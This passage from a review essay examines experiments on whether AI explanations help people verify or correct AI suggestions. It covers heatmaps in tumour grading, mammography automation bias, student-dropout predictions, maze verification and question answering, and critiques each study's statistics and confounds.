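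Peng, Garg and Kleinberg prove a more general limit on fixed rules for when to defer in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, meaning that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Any fixed rule for combining these probabilities will sometimes do worse than the less accurate party, unless it essentially always defers to the same one. The doctor's rule of deferring on rare conditions is compatible with this result, because it works for the scans described but would fail in a hospital where the AI was even worse at rare conditions than the doctor. To decide when to defer, a person needs to know something about where each party goes wrong, and confidence alone doesn't provide this.

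### Do plausible explanations make doctors agree?

The theorems assume that people are more likely to accept an answer when its explanation seems more plausible. To test this, Jin and colleagues reanalysed an earlier two-step experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans and graded the tumour in each as high or low. The AI's grade came with a heatmap, and the surgeons rated from 0 to 10 how closely the highlighted area matched their clinical judgement.

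Surgeons rated the heatmap's plausibility 6.45 on average in the 649 decisions where their final grade agreed with the AI's, and 3.82 in the 95 where it didn't. The researchers then adjusted for how easy each scan was, as measured by the surgeons' average accuracy on it. They estimated that surgeons would agree with the AI 94% of the time after a plausible heatmap (rated above 5) and 77% of the time after an implausible one, and interpreted the difference of 17 percentage points as an effect of plausibility.

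The effect could also run the other way. A surgeon who already thinks a tumour is high-grade may rate the AI's heatmap more highly when the AI agrees, particularly when asked how well the heatmap matches their own judgement. Adjusting for the difficulty of the scan does not rule this out, because surgeons can hold different opinions about the same scan. Some surgeons may also tend both to rate heatmaps highly and to accept the AI's answers. The main statistical test treated the 744 decisions as independent, although they came from only 35 people, so its very small p-value overstates how certain the result is.

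Jin and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness, which is that with only two grades to choose from, a surgeon who agrees with the AI may have been following their own opinion. They suggest this probably makes the measured difference too small. They may be right if the ratings caused the decisions. But if agreeing with the AI raised surgeons' ratings, the surgeons who followed their own opinion would make the difference larger.

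Researchers could partly check this with the initial grades, by taking only the surgeons who first disagreed with the AI and seeing whether those who rated the heatmap highly were more likely to change their minds. But a surgeon might have rated the heatmap more highly after accepting the AI's answer. A better test would be to show different surgeons the same scan and AI grade, but randomly assign them more or less plausible heatmaps. The insulin experiment described earlier did something similar by shuffling the patient factors in some of its explanations.

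The neurosurgeon study shows that plausibility and agreement are correlated, but it does not establish that plausible heatmaps persuaded anyone. It also did not assign or ask about motives, so its averages combine surgeons checking a suggestion they already shared with surgeons trying to settle a disagreement.

### Do more plausible methods mislead more often?

Jin and colleagues also compared 16 methods of feature attribution on a tumour-grading task. They used five neural networks that differed only in their random starting values and were right about 89% of the time on average. Each method produced 370 heatmaps, one for each of 74 test scans on each network. The researchers scored plausibility by how much of the highlighting lay inside a tumour outline that people had drawn, and no doctor rated these heatmaps.

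The comparison defined "misleading" more narrowly than usual. A heatmap counted as misleading if its plausibility score, from 0 to 1, was more than 0.75 above the probability the network gave the correct grade. A heatmap lying almost entirely within the tumour would count, for example, if the network gave the correct grade a probability of only 10%.

Methods with higher average plausibility produced a larger share of misleading heatmaps (rank correlation 0.84). This suggests that a developer who picks the method with the highest plausibility score would tend to get one that often produces convincing heatmaps for wrong answers.

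Part of this correlation follows from the definition, however. A heatmap with a plausibility below 0.75 cannot count as misleading, however wrong the network is, so methods that rarely score that high will look safe. A method could in principle earn a high average and still rarely mislead, by being plausible only when the network was right, but the measure of plausibility made this unlikely. The outline shows where the tumour is, whereas the network's task was to grade how aggressive it was, so a heatmap can cover the tumour perfectly whatever the grade.

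The methods also differed in how faithful they were to the networks, but the five most faithful had similar scores. Among those five, the more plausible methods again tended to produce more misleading heatmaps, though five methods are too few for a statistical test. The comparison is best read as a warning against choosing a method by its average plausibility. A developer who wants to help doctors verify answers should instead compare a method's plausibility on right answers with its plausibility on wrong ones.

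### Valuing explanations by the decisions they improve

Plausibility is only one way an explanation can affect a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, leave plausibility out and value an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. To use their method, researchers specify the person's options, what might be true, and how good each option would be in each case. In one of their examples, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if it finds the disease and 0 if the patient didn't have it. Not ordering one scores 0.5.

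The calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows how all the available information relates to the truth. Researchers compare this decision-maker's score when given the details of each case with its score when given only the overall frequencies. The difference is the most anyone could gain from using the case details. In the biopsy example, which used real hospital data, the difference was about 0.12, or a quarter of the score from frequencies alone.

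Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation adds nothing for the ideal agent. The system computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, and the agent has already extracted everything useful from those. Explanations can help people only because people miss things in the input that an explanation might bring to their attention.

Researchers therefore next collect people's decisions without the explanation and calculate how much of the possible gain those decisions miss. They then work out how much of the missed gain the explanation could supply by itself. Finally, they measure the explanation's actual effect by comparing people who receive it with people who receive only the same case and prediction.

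Guo and colleagues applied the method to two earlier studies. In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were poor at this without explanations, and their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. All the explanations tested improved their accuracy:

| Explanation of the AI's judgement | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
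|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of influential words | 10 | 7 to 13 |
| Two similar reviews | 8 | 4 to 11 |
| Heatmap of randomly chosen words | 7 | 3 to 10 |

The random heatmap's highlights contained no information about the review or the model, yet they produced most of the improvement that the real heatmap did. People may have been more willing to follow the AI when its answer came with something that looked like an explanation. That alone would raise their accuracy on a task where the AI is much better than they are, just as raising *b* does in the formula. Bansal, Wu and colleagues noted a similar pattern in earlier research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, where explanations had improved performance only when the AI alone outperformed both the person and the best team.

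Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments with an AI about as accurate as the participants, who judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four kinds of explanation, including one written by experts, changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. This is the other study that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, and they found that the explanations contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions lacked. They argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result in advance, although they already knew the result when they applied it.

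These figures are averages over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. An explanation that made people accept the AI's answer more often in both could have an average effect near zero, so a small effect doesn't show that the explanation misled nobody. Researchers would have to report the two kinds of case separately to measure how often explanations mislead people.

*In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation has to let people check the answer. Guo and colleagues disagree, because information can help a person without revealing the answer. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable may lead a doctor to rely on information about the patient that the model lacks. An implausible heatmap could similarly give the doctor a reason to look again, even though it wouldn't show the right diagnosis.

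Jin and colleagues regard faithfulness as the basic test that every explanation should pass, whereas Guo and colleagues describe properties such as faithfulness as neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. Much of this apparent conflict disappears once it is clear why someone is checking the explanation. Someone verifying a diagnosis could benefit from an unfaithful explanation, as long as it looked worse when the diagnosis was wrong. But someone who suspects bias wants to know what information the model used, and an unfaithful explanation would mislead them about that.

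Researchers can adapt the decision-theoretic method to these other motives by changing what the person has to find out. In another demonstration, Guo and colleagues trained two language models, one with toxic comments in its training data and one without. A judge had to tell which model was which from a comment and a list of the internal features that mattered most to the model. Three features gave an ideal judge nearly all the information it needed. But five features improved the accuracy of the actual judge, another language model standing in for people, by only 4 points.

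When the purpose is learning, researchers could test people on a new question that they answer later without the AI. Whatever the purpose, researchers must know the correct answer before they can score anyone's decision. They can look up a patient's eventual diagnosis, but they seldom know for certain what a commercial model relied on, so they usually study bias by training a model with a flaw they chose.

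## When user and AI disagree, does the explanation show who is right?

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. An explanation should be especially useful then, because the disagreement does not reveal which one. Most laypeople in the *EUCA* interviews said they would want an explanation after an unexpected prediction. If explanations show who is right, people should often switch to the AI's answer when it is right and seldom when it is wrong.

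### An experiment on student dropout

Laura Spillner and colleagues recorded such switches in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*. Their experiment used data on real university students in Portugal, including grades, credits, family background and debts. Paid online participants predicted whether each student would graduate or drop out, before and after seeing the AI's prediction. Each participant judged 15 students, and the AI was right about 11 of them. The researchers did not tell participants which answers were correct.

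The analysis covered 283 participants in four groups. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other three also saw how much each fact about the student had contributed to the prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, as a bar chart, or as written text.

Participants spent 54% as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that contradicted both the AI and the data. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow the instruction. For all of them, the AI had agreed with their first answer, and the student was the easiest of the 15 to judge. Some may have read the instruction and ignored it because following it meant giving an answer they thought was wrong. But in 45% of all cases, participants spent less than five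 seconds on their second answer, so many probably never saw the instruction.

The extra time after a disagreement included thinking about the student again, so it was not necessarily spent reading. There was no clear sign that the 54% ratio differed between groups, even though one group had no explanation to read. Participants who took longer did not do better. Final answers given within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% of those that took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because harder cases took longer.

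When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. They could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but the explanations may not be the reason. Participants could look at the student's data again, and they may have felt less sure of their first answer when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, about the same as the AI's.

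### Written explanations and experience with AI

Written explanations and bar charts made people more willing to switch, while highlights had no clear effect. For participants without prior experience of AI, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with written explanations as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with bar charts. Spillner and colleagues describe participants as 6.5 times "as likely" to switch, but this exaggerates the difference because 6.5 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If 36% of people would switch without an explanation, then 79% would switch with a written one, which is just over twice as many. The 6.5 estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 22.

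Being more willing to switch helps only if people can tell when to do it. Among those who saw written explanations, this depended on their experience with AI:

| Prior experience with AI | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Yes | 51.1% | 36.9% |

The written explanations persuaded inexperienced participants almost equally often whether the AI was right or wrong. Experienced participants were more selective, switching to the AI's answer 14 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but that gap was no larger than the average for the whole experiment. With bar charts, experienced participants switched less often when the AI was right (53%) than when it was wrong (59%).

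These comparisons can suggest hypotheses but not settle them. The researchers designed the experiment to study trust and turned to these questions after noticing how little time people spent on the explanations. They did not test the differences within these subgroups statistically, and the AI was wrong about only four of the 15 students.

The groups that saw different forms of explanation also saw predictions from different sources. In the first round, the researchers tested highlights and no explanation, using predictions they had scripted and explanations they had made to fit them. In the second, they tested text and bar charts, using a real model they had deliberately weakened. This difference could account for some of the apparent effect of written explanations. The researchers also didn't ask participants why they looked at an explanation, so we can only infer that those who disagreed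 with the AI were trying to find out who was right.

### What switching does to accuracy

In the previous section's example, a doctor reads 70 of 100 scans correctly, an AI reads 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 38 scans. The AI is right on 24 of these (63%) and the doctor on 14. Both are wrong on another 6 scans.

A doctor who could not tell who was right would do best to follow the AI in every disagreement. The next table applies the switching rates from the dropout experiment to the 38 scans. It assumes the doctor never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it.

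| What the doctor does after a disagreement | Scans read correctly out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Never switches | 70 |
| Switches at the experiment's average rates (48% and 34%) | 76.8 |
| Switches like experienced participants with written explanations | 77.1 |
| Switches like inexperienced participants with written explanations | 78.1 |
| Always follows the AI | 80 |
| Always identifies who is right | 94 |

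At the average rates, the doctor corrects 11.5 errors and introduces 4.8. This is better than working alone but worse than deferring to the AI. To outperform the AI while still accepting 34% of its errors, the doctor would have to accept its answer in about 62% of the disagreements where the AI is right.

The inexperienced participants hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their rates produce a higher score than the experienced participants' rates because they followed the more accurate reader more often.

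When the AI is less accurate than the user, the same willingness to switch does harm. Yao (2026), in *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, asked 70 people to judge whether short news items were true, before and after seeing advice from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Their first answers were right about 74% of the time, so the AI was right in only about a third of the disagreements.

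Based on Yao's counts, participants switched to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements when the AI was right and 41% when it was wrong. They were slightly more selective than the participants in the dropout experiment, yet their accuracy on items with AI advice fell by about 3 percentage points. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI made no visible difference. When the AI was wrong, participants switched from a correct answer to the AI's in 46 of 140 judgements with the standard highlights and 45 of 140 with the prediction alone.

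### The errors that nobody questions

Even a doctor who resolved every disagreement correctly would misread the 6 scans on which both the doctor and the AI are wrong. People who consult explanations only after a disagreement are likely to miss such errors, because nothing prompts them to check. When the AI agreed with them, participants in the dropout experiment changed their answer in fewer than 1% of cases. In Yao's experiment, people who gave the same wrong answer as the AI abandoned it in only 8 of 174 cases.

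People can reasonably be somewhat less careful when the AI agrees with them. In the example, the doctor and the AI agree on 62 scans and are right on 56 of them, so agreement raises the chance that the doctor is right from 70% to 90%. Most people with limited time would do better to spend it on disagreements. But errors that the user and the AI share are hard to spot, and an explanation that looks convincing makes them harder to spot.

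The figure of 6 scans is also correct only if the person's errors and the AI's are independent, but the same cases are often hard for both. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, analysed 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The clinicians diagnosed each lesion on two occasions, once without AI and once with an AI that explained its answer. The clinicians alone were right 66% of the time, and the AI 80%.

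The clinicians' first diagnosis and the AI's were both wrong 150 times, compared with about 100 expected if their errors were independent. The clinicians were wrong again afterward in 131 of these cases, about a third of all their errors with the AI's help. Wies and colleagues call the clinicians' and the AI's correctness independent because the clinicians made their first diagnosis without advice. The AI couldn't have influenced that diagnosis, but the same lesion could still have misled both.

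The blind spot, where the AI agrees with a user's mistake, can account for a much larger share of errors. In *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), eleven physicians diagnosed recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's answer, and finally with an explanation as well. More than two-thirds of the errors occurred when the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis. The physicians described their reasoning aloud, and in these cases they appeared to trust the AI blindly and looked for no further information. The sample was small, and the share depends on how often an AI makes the same mistakes as its users.

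Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma distinguish three proposals for handling a disagreement between a clinician and an AI: the clinician defers to the AI, overrules it, or asks a second human. None of these applies when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake. The ethicists Kempt and Nagel argue that an AI can serve as the second opinion unless it clearly disagrees with the physician. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, in *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, warn that this overlooks false confirmation, in which the AI supports a wrong diagnosis. In his thesis, Rosenbacke proposes that the need for further checks should depend on the risk to the patient and the AI's accuracy. This seems sensible, since asking a second person about every agreement would lose much of the time the AI saves.

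In breast screening, a case that no one questions may get only seconds of attention. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied about 460,000 women in Germany, where radiologists could choose to use software that tagged some mammograms as normal. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those the software left unclassified, and 99 seconds on those it rated highly suspicious. Mammograms tagged as normal are probably easier to read, so the tag may not have caused all of the difference.

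A smaller experiment tested what happens when the AI misses a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme. The readers read mammograms first alone and later with software that marked suspicious areas. An unmarked mammogram gave them no explanation to examine. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), the typical reader working alone caught 71% of the cancers that the software missed, but only 39% when using the software. Readers also looked at these mammograms slightly less intensively with the software, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47.

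The readers coped better with false alarms, which they could inspect and reject. On 14 normal mammograms that the software had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with its help and 21% without. The marks came with suspicion scores, which were only 10% and 35% in one published example, so low scores may have reassured readers.

### What clinicians do when an AI disagrees

In the melanoma data, the clinicians and the AI disagreed in 505 cases. The clinicians changed their diagnosis in 199 of the 359 cases where the AI was right (55%), and abandoned a correct diagnosis in 64 of the 146 cases where it was wrong (44%). Their accuracy rose to 73%, still below the AI's 80%.

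These rates overstate how often the AI changed a clinician's mind, because at least two weeks separated the readings. Clinicians also changed their diagnosis in 77 of the 1,003 cases where the AI had agreed with them, so some of the changes were probably ordinary inconsistency.

Explanations made only a small difference. When the AI was right and the clinician had been wrong, clinicians failed to adopt the correct diagnosis 170 times after seeing the AI's answer alone and 160 times after seeing the answer with an explanation. Since these were also separate readings, the ten-case difference is weak evidence that the explanations helped.

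In a study by Wies and colleagues, the 15 clinicians who had outperformed the AI made 26 errors alone and 38 with its help. The researchers say this confirms an earlier claim that AI support made the best clinicians less accurate. But these clinicians were selected for an unusually good first result, so they would probably have done worse the second time even without AI. The AI may also have contributed, because 12 of the 38 errors came from clinicians changing a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

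More recent evidence comes from breast screening, where the German software also had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and marked the region of concern. Eisemann and colleagues report that radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and 204 of these led to a cancer diagnosis. That was about 12% of all cancers found in the group screened with AI support, although a second radiologist also read each mammogram and might have caught some of them. Disagreement can therefore lead experts to correct a mistake, but we can't tell from these results whether the marked region helped or the alert alone would have been enough. Some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may also have marked real cancers.

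Radiologists in a Swedish trial seem to have trusted an AI's flag less than a colleague's. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes the trial, led by Karin Dembrower, of nearly 55,000 women. Radiologists discussed each mammogram that the AI or either of two readers had flagged, then decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Cancer found among those recalled |
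|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |

For every 1,000 mammograms flagged, the discussions therefore led to about 5 cancer diagnoses when only a radiologist had flagged them and about 10 when only the AI had. This suggests that the radiologists dismissed the AI too readily. The researchers suggest that the AI may instead have flagged cancers whose signs are less obvious to radiologists. In that case, showing where the AI found something suspicious may not be enough, because radiologists can look at the right place and still see nothing wrong. The women recalled after an AI flag may also have been the clearest cases, so the 22% may not apply to those the radiologists decided not to recall.

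The strongest evidence that an explanation can help comes from a study of six breast radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026) reports that they read 200 mammograms first without AI, then with an AI's rating of how suspicious each one was, and finally with a heatmap as well. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the ratings up or down by one category. *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports automation bias, the tendency to go along with the AI, in 36% of the altered cases without heatmaps and about 17% with them. Among the least experienced radiologists, the rate fell from 41.7% to 20.0% with heatmaps, according to AuntMinnieEurope.

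But the radiologists always saw the heatmaps in their last session, so they may have improved with practice. The errors may also have been easier to detect than an AI's own mistakes. If the researchers changed the rating but not the heatmap, the heatmap would have reflected the AI's original assessment and could have exposed the change. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap usually reflects the same mistake.

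An earlier simulation suggests that experts may notice bad advice without using the explanation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, had 19 intensive-care physicians treat a mannequin representing a patient with sepsis. Each physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI's recommended doses, with four explanations on the same screen, and could revise their decision. The AI was fictional, and some of its recommendations were deliberately unsafe.

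The screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings for each type did not correlate with how much they looked at it. An experienced physician may recognise a dangerous dose without needing to know why the AI suggested it.

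### Defending the first answer

Disagreement can also make people defend their own answer. In the dropout experiment, participants who had taken longer over their first answer were less likely to abandon it, even though slower first answers were no more accurate than quick ones. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people become attached to a choice they have thought about in detail. If so, requiring a first answer, which some designers recommend to guard against overreliance, could also increase underreliance.

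Rosenbacke found similar behaviour among the eleven physicians. Some kept a wrong first diagnosis after the AI had given the right one, which he calls commitment bias. People may also use an explanation selectively. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues in which participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. The participants used the AI's explanations to justify their original decisions, but did not change their minds when the explanations contradicted those decisions.

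Rosbach and colleagues tested this tendency with numerical estimates, where the AI can disagree by a little or a lot. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts gave more weight to the AI's estimate when it was close to their own first estimate, even when their own was wrong. An AI estimate that matched theirs also tended to make them more confident. The researchers interpret this as confirmation bias. Part of the pattern would appear even without bias, because an expert who ignored the AI and repeated their first estimate would still end up close to an AI estimate that was near it.

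Unexpectedly, time pressure made the experts rely on the AI more overall, but their reliance depended less on whether it agreed with them. They may have had less time to defend their first estimate, or less confidence in it because they had made it in a hurry.

Sticking with a first answer is sometimes right. If a doctor is right 90% of the time and the AI 80%, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers, the doctor is right in 69% of their disagreements. Such a doctor should usually keep their diagnosis unless the explanation gives a good reason to change it. But people may not know how accurate they are. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) describes experiments in which misjudging their own competence could make people rely on an AI too little, and misjudging the AI's competence could make them rely on it too much. It also reports that explanations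 could give people an illusion of understanding, which can lead to overreliance.

Feeling more confident after seeing the AI's answer does not show that a person has settled the disagreement correctly. In the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions before and after receiving fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, but the doctors' confidence rose by 5.7 points.

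Yao found that people's confidence rose by 10.8 points on a 100-point scale when the AI was right and by 1.3 when it was wrong. But word highlights increased confidence without improving accuracy. Among people who saw only the AI's prediction, confidence rose by 5.1 points and accuracy fell by 4.3 percentage points. Among those who also saw the highlights, confidence rose by 8.1 points and accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points.

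## Do explanations help people verify an AI's suggestion?

People often have no answer of their own for an AI's suggestion to contradict. They may be inclined to accept the suggestion but want to confirm that it is right. If they did this by working out the answer themselves, the AI would have saved them no effort. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* builds a theory on this point. It argues that explanations can produce complementary performance only to the extent that they let people check the AI's answer, which in practice means that checking must be easier than solving the problem.

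### Checking an answer and working it out

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze. An AI reports that there is a way through and draws the path. A person can trace the path, and if it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the AI is right. Without the drawing, they would have to search the maze themselves or take the AI's word for it. Fok and Weld compare this to a class of computer science problems whose solutions may take exponentially long to find but are quick to check.

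Most explanations don't give people steps they can follow to check the AI's suggestion. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and gender as its main reasons. A judge can confirm both from the file and still not know whether the defendant will reoffend. Even if the list accurately describes how the model reached its prediction, it doesn't show that the prediction is correct.

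The same type of explanation can let people check an AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, a reader can confirm the answer by reading that sentence. In another of the paper's examples, an AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects, but the reviewer went on to call the film terrible. A reader has to read the whole review to find that out, which is the task the AI was supposed to help with.

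Even in the maze, a path can confirm the AI's answer but can't disprove it. If the path crosses a wall, the AI's reason is bad, but there may still be another way through. Whether a path can confirm the answer also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, a path to one exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help. But in a maze with several routes to each exit, readers can't tell by tracing a path whether it is the shortest, so they would have to take that on trust.

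When a check is available, it can save a lot of work. Suppose a maze takes 60 seconds to solve and 10 seconds to check, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Someone who checks every path, and solves a maze only when the AI's path fails, makes no mistakes and averages 22 seconds per maze (10 for the check, plus 60 for one maze in five).

Being able to check an AI's answers can make even a poor AI useful. In one of the paper's examples, a person who is right 80% of the time sorts images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right 10% of the time. If they can always tell when the AI is right, they reach 82%, because they accept all of its right answers and none of its wrong ones.

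To support the theory, Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from earlier experiments:

| Did the explanation allow people to check the answer? | Did the team outperform both the person and the AI? | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but teams also did so without explanations | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The pattern is striking, but the researchers themselves decided which explanations allowed checking, and the results were already public when they did. The tasks also differed in other ways that could have contributed to the result. Four of the five successful tasks involved answering questions and the fifth was a maze, while most of the others involved predictions or classifications.

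### What makes checking worth the effort

People may not check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from a right answer. Accepting the AI's suggestion takes almost no effort, so people will tend to accept it unless checking is easy or they would lose a lot by being wrong.

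In the earlier figures, checking with a path to trace takes 22 seconds per maze and prevents one error in every five mazes, so preventing one error takes 110 seconds. Without the path, the person has to solve every maze, and preventing one error takes 300 seconds. For someone who values their time at $12 an hour, that time is worth about 37 cents with the path and $1 without it. If each right answer earned 50 cents, verifying the AI's suggestion would be worthwhile with the path but not without it. If each earned 1 cent, it would not be worthwhile in either case.

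Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five online experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time, compared with 83.5% for people working alone in pilot studies. When the AI was wrong, the path it gave went through a wall.

| What the researchers varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | The path reduced overreliance in large mazes, with no clear effect in small or medium ones |
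| Highlighted path or written directions | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted path in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the path made the AI's error | Overreliance was lowest when the error was most obvious |
| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Overreliance was lower with the higher payment |
| Credits offered for doing without an explanation | People gave up more credits for explanations in harder mazes, and for ones that were easier to use |

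When participants saw only the AI's suggestion, they overrelied on it more in medium mazes than in small ones, as the account predicts. The researchers also expected the highlighted path to help in medium mazes, but it did not clearly do so. It did help in large mazes (50 by 50 squares), where accuracy also rose.

The comparison with written directions is the most informative because both explanations gave the same path. One showed it on the maze, while the other listed every step ("left, up, right") for readers to follow. The written directions seemed no better than no explanation, probably because they took more effort to use.

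In the third experiment, one version of the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version had about 45 opportunities to accept a wrong suggestion, and none of them did. This suggests that people reject answers they know to be wrong, but designers could rarely build such an explanation, because an AI that could mark where its path crossed a wall could also have avoided suggesting that exit.

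The payment experiment comes closest to changing people's reasons for checking. Participants did half of the mazes at each of two pay rates, and followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer paid 50 cents. But payment changes how much people want the right answer, not whether they are trying to confirm the AI's suggestion, find fault with it or learn from it. The experiment also had the limits of a one-step design.

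The main limitation is that tracing the explanation revealed every error. The chest X-ray heatmaps described earlier did not reveal errors this way, because they looked similar for false alarms and real findings. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to highlights that show only which parts of an image or sentence influenced a prediction, or to high-stakes decisions.

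### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues' experiments, published in 2021, are the best-known evidence that explanations can make people agree with an AI more often without helping them verify its suggestions. Besides the book and beer reviews described earlier, the experiments used logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The experiments compared explanations with a strong baseline, in which people saw the AI's answer and how confident it was.

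On all three tasks, people who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone. On the beer reviews, for example, they were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI and 82% for people alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the reviews or the logic questions.

Although explanations had no overall effect, on the beer reviews and logic questions they tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct.

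The book reviews are an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw highlights for its answer were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these reviews correctly on their own, and they saw after each answer whether they had been right. The researchers suggest that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learned to rely on it less. If so, their knowledge of the subject and the feedback helped them, and the explanation may have contributed little.

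Participants' opinions did not reliably reflect these effects. On the beer reviews, 70% found the AI's assistance useful when it came with expert explanations that also argued for the other answer if the AI was unsure, compared with 57% when it came with a confidence score. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of assistance on either task.

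Fok and Weld explain these results by arguing that highlighted words can't settle whether a review is positive. Vasconcelos and colleagues instead suggest that the reviews were too easy for an explanation to save any effort, and that the explanations of the logic questions were too complicated. Both accounts came after the results, but an experiment with much longer reviews could help to separate them. If effort matters, highlights should start to reduce overreliance as the reviews get longer, whereas if highlights can't settle the answer, they shouldn't help at any length.

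### Helpful highlights for wrong answers

Question answering should be a good case for Fok and Weld's theory because the answer is often in the text. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people short passages, each with a question and an answer attributed to an AI. Participants had to decide whether each answer was correct. This task gave them the aim of verifying the AI more directly than most of the experiments described so far. Each person judged eight answers, four of which were wrong, but wasn't told how many wrong answers to expect.

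Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. The results for the groups that saw highlights, and for a comparison group that saw none, were as follows:

| Highlights shown with the answer | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Words scored by integrated gradients, a feature attribution method | 81% |
| None | 79% |
| Words scored by another feature attribution method | 73% |
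| Words chosen by people | 72% |
| The answer itself | 72% |

People rated the highlights chosen by other people as more helpful than those from integrated gradients, by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. Yet the group that saw the integrated gradients highlights made more correct judgements. They also took longer, and Pafla and colleagues speculate that the poor highlights made them examine the answers more carefully. If they are right, a helpful explanation is useful when the answer is correct but can lead people to accept a wrong answer by giving them a reason to stop checking.

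One question, about the title Genghis Khan received posthumously, shows how this could happen. The correct answer was Khagan, but the AI answered "founder of the Yuan dynasty". The passage says he was posthumously declared the founder of that dynasty, and some of the highlighted words came from that phrase. A reader who checked them would find that the passage supported what the AI had said, and might not notice that being a founder isn't a title. The highlighting only shows that the AI's words are in the text, whereas the highlighted sentence in the Einstein example answers the question.

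However, the experiment doesn't establish that helpful highlights lowered anyone's performance. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and most groups had only 15 people. Also, the wrong answers shown with human highlights were people's mistakes, so they may have been more or less convincing than the model's.

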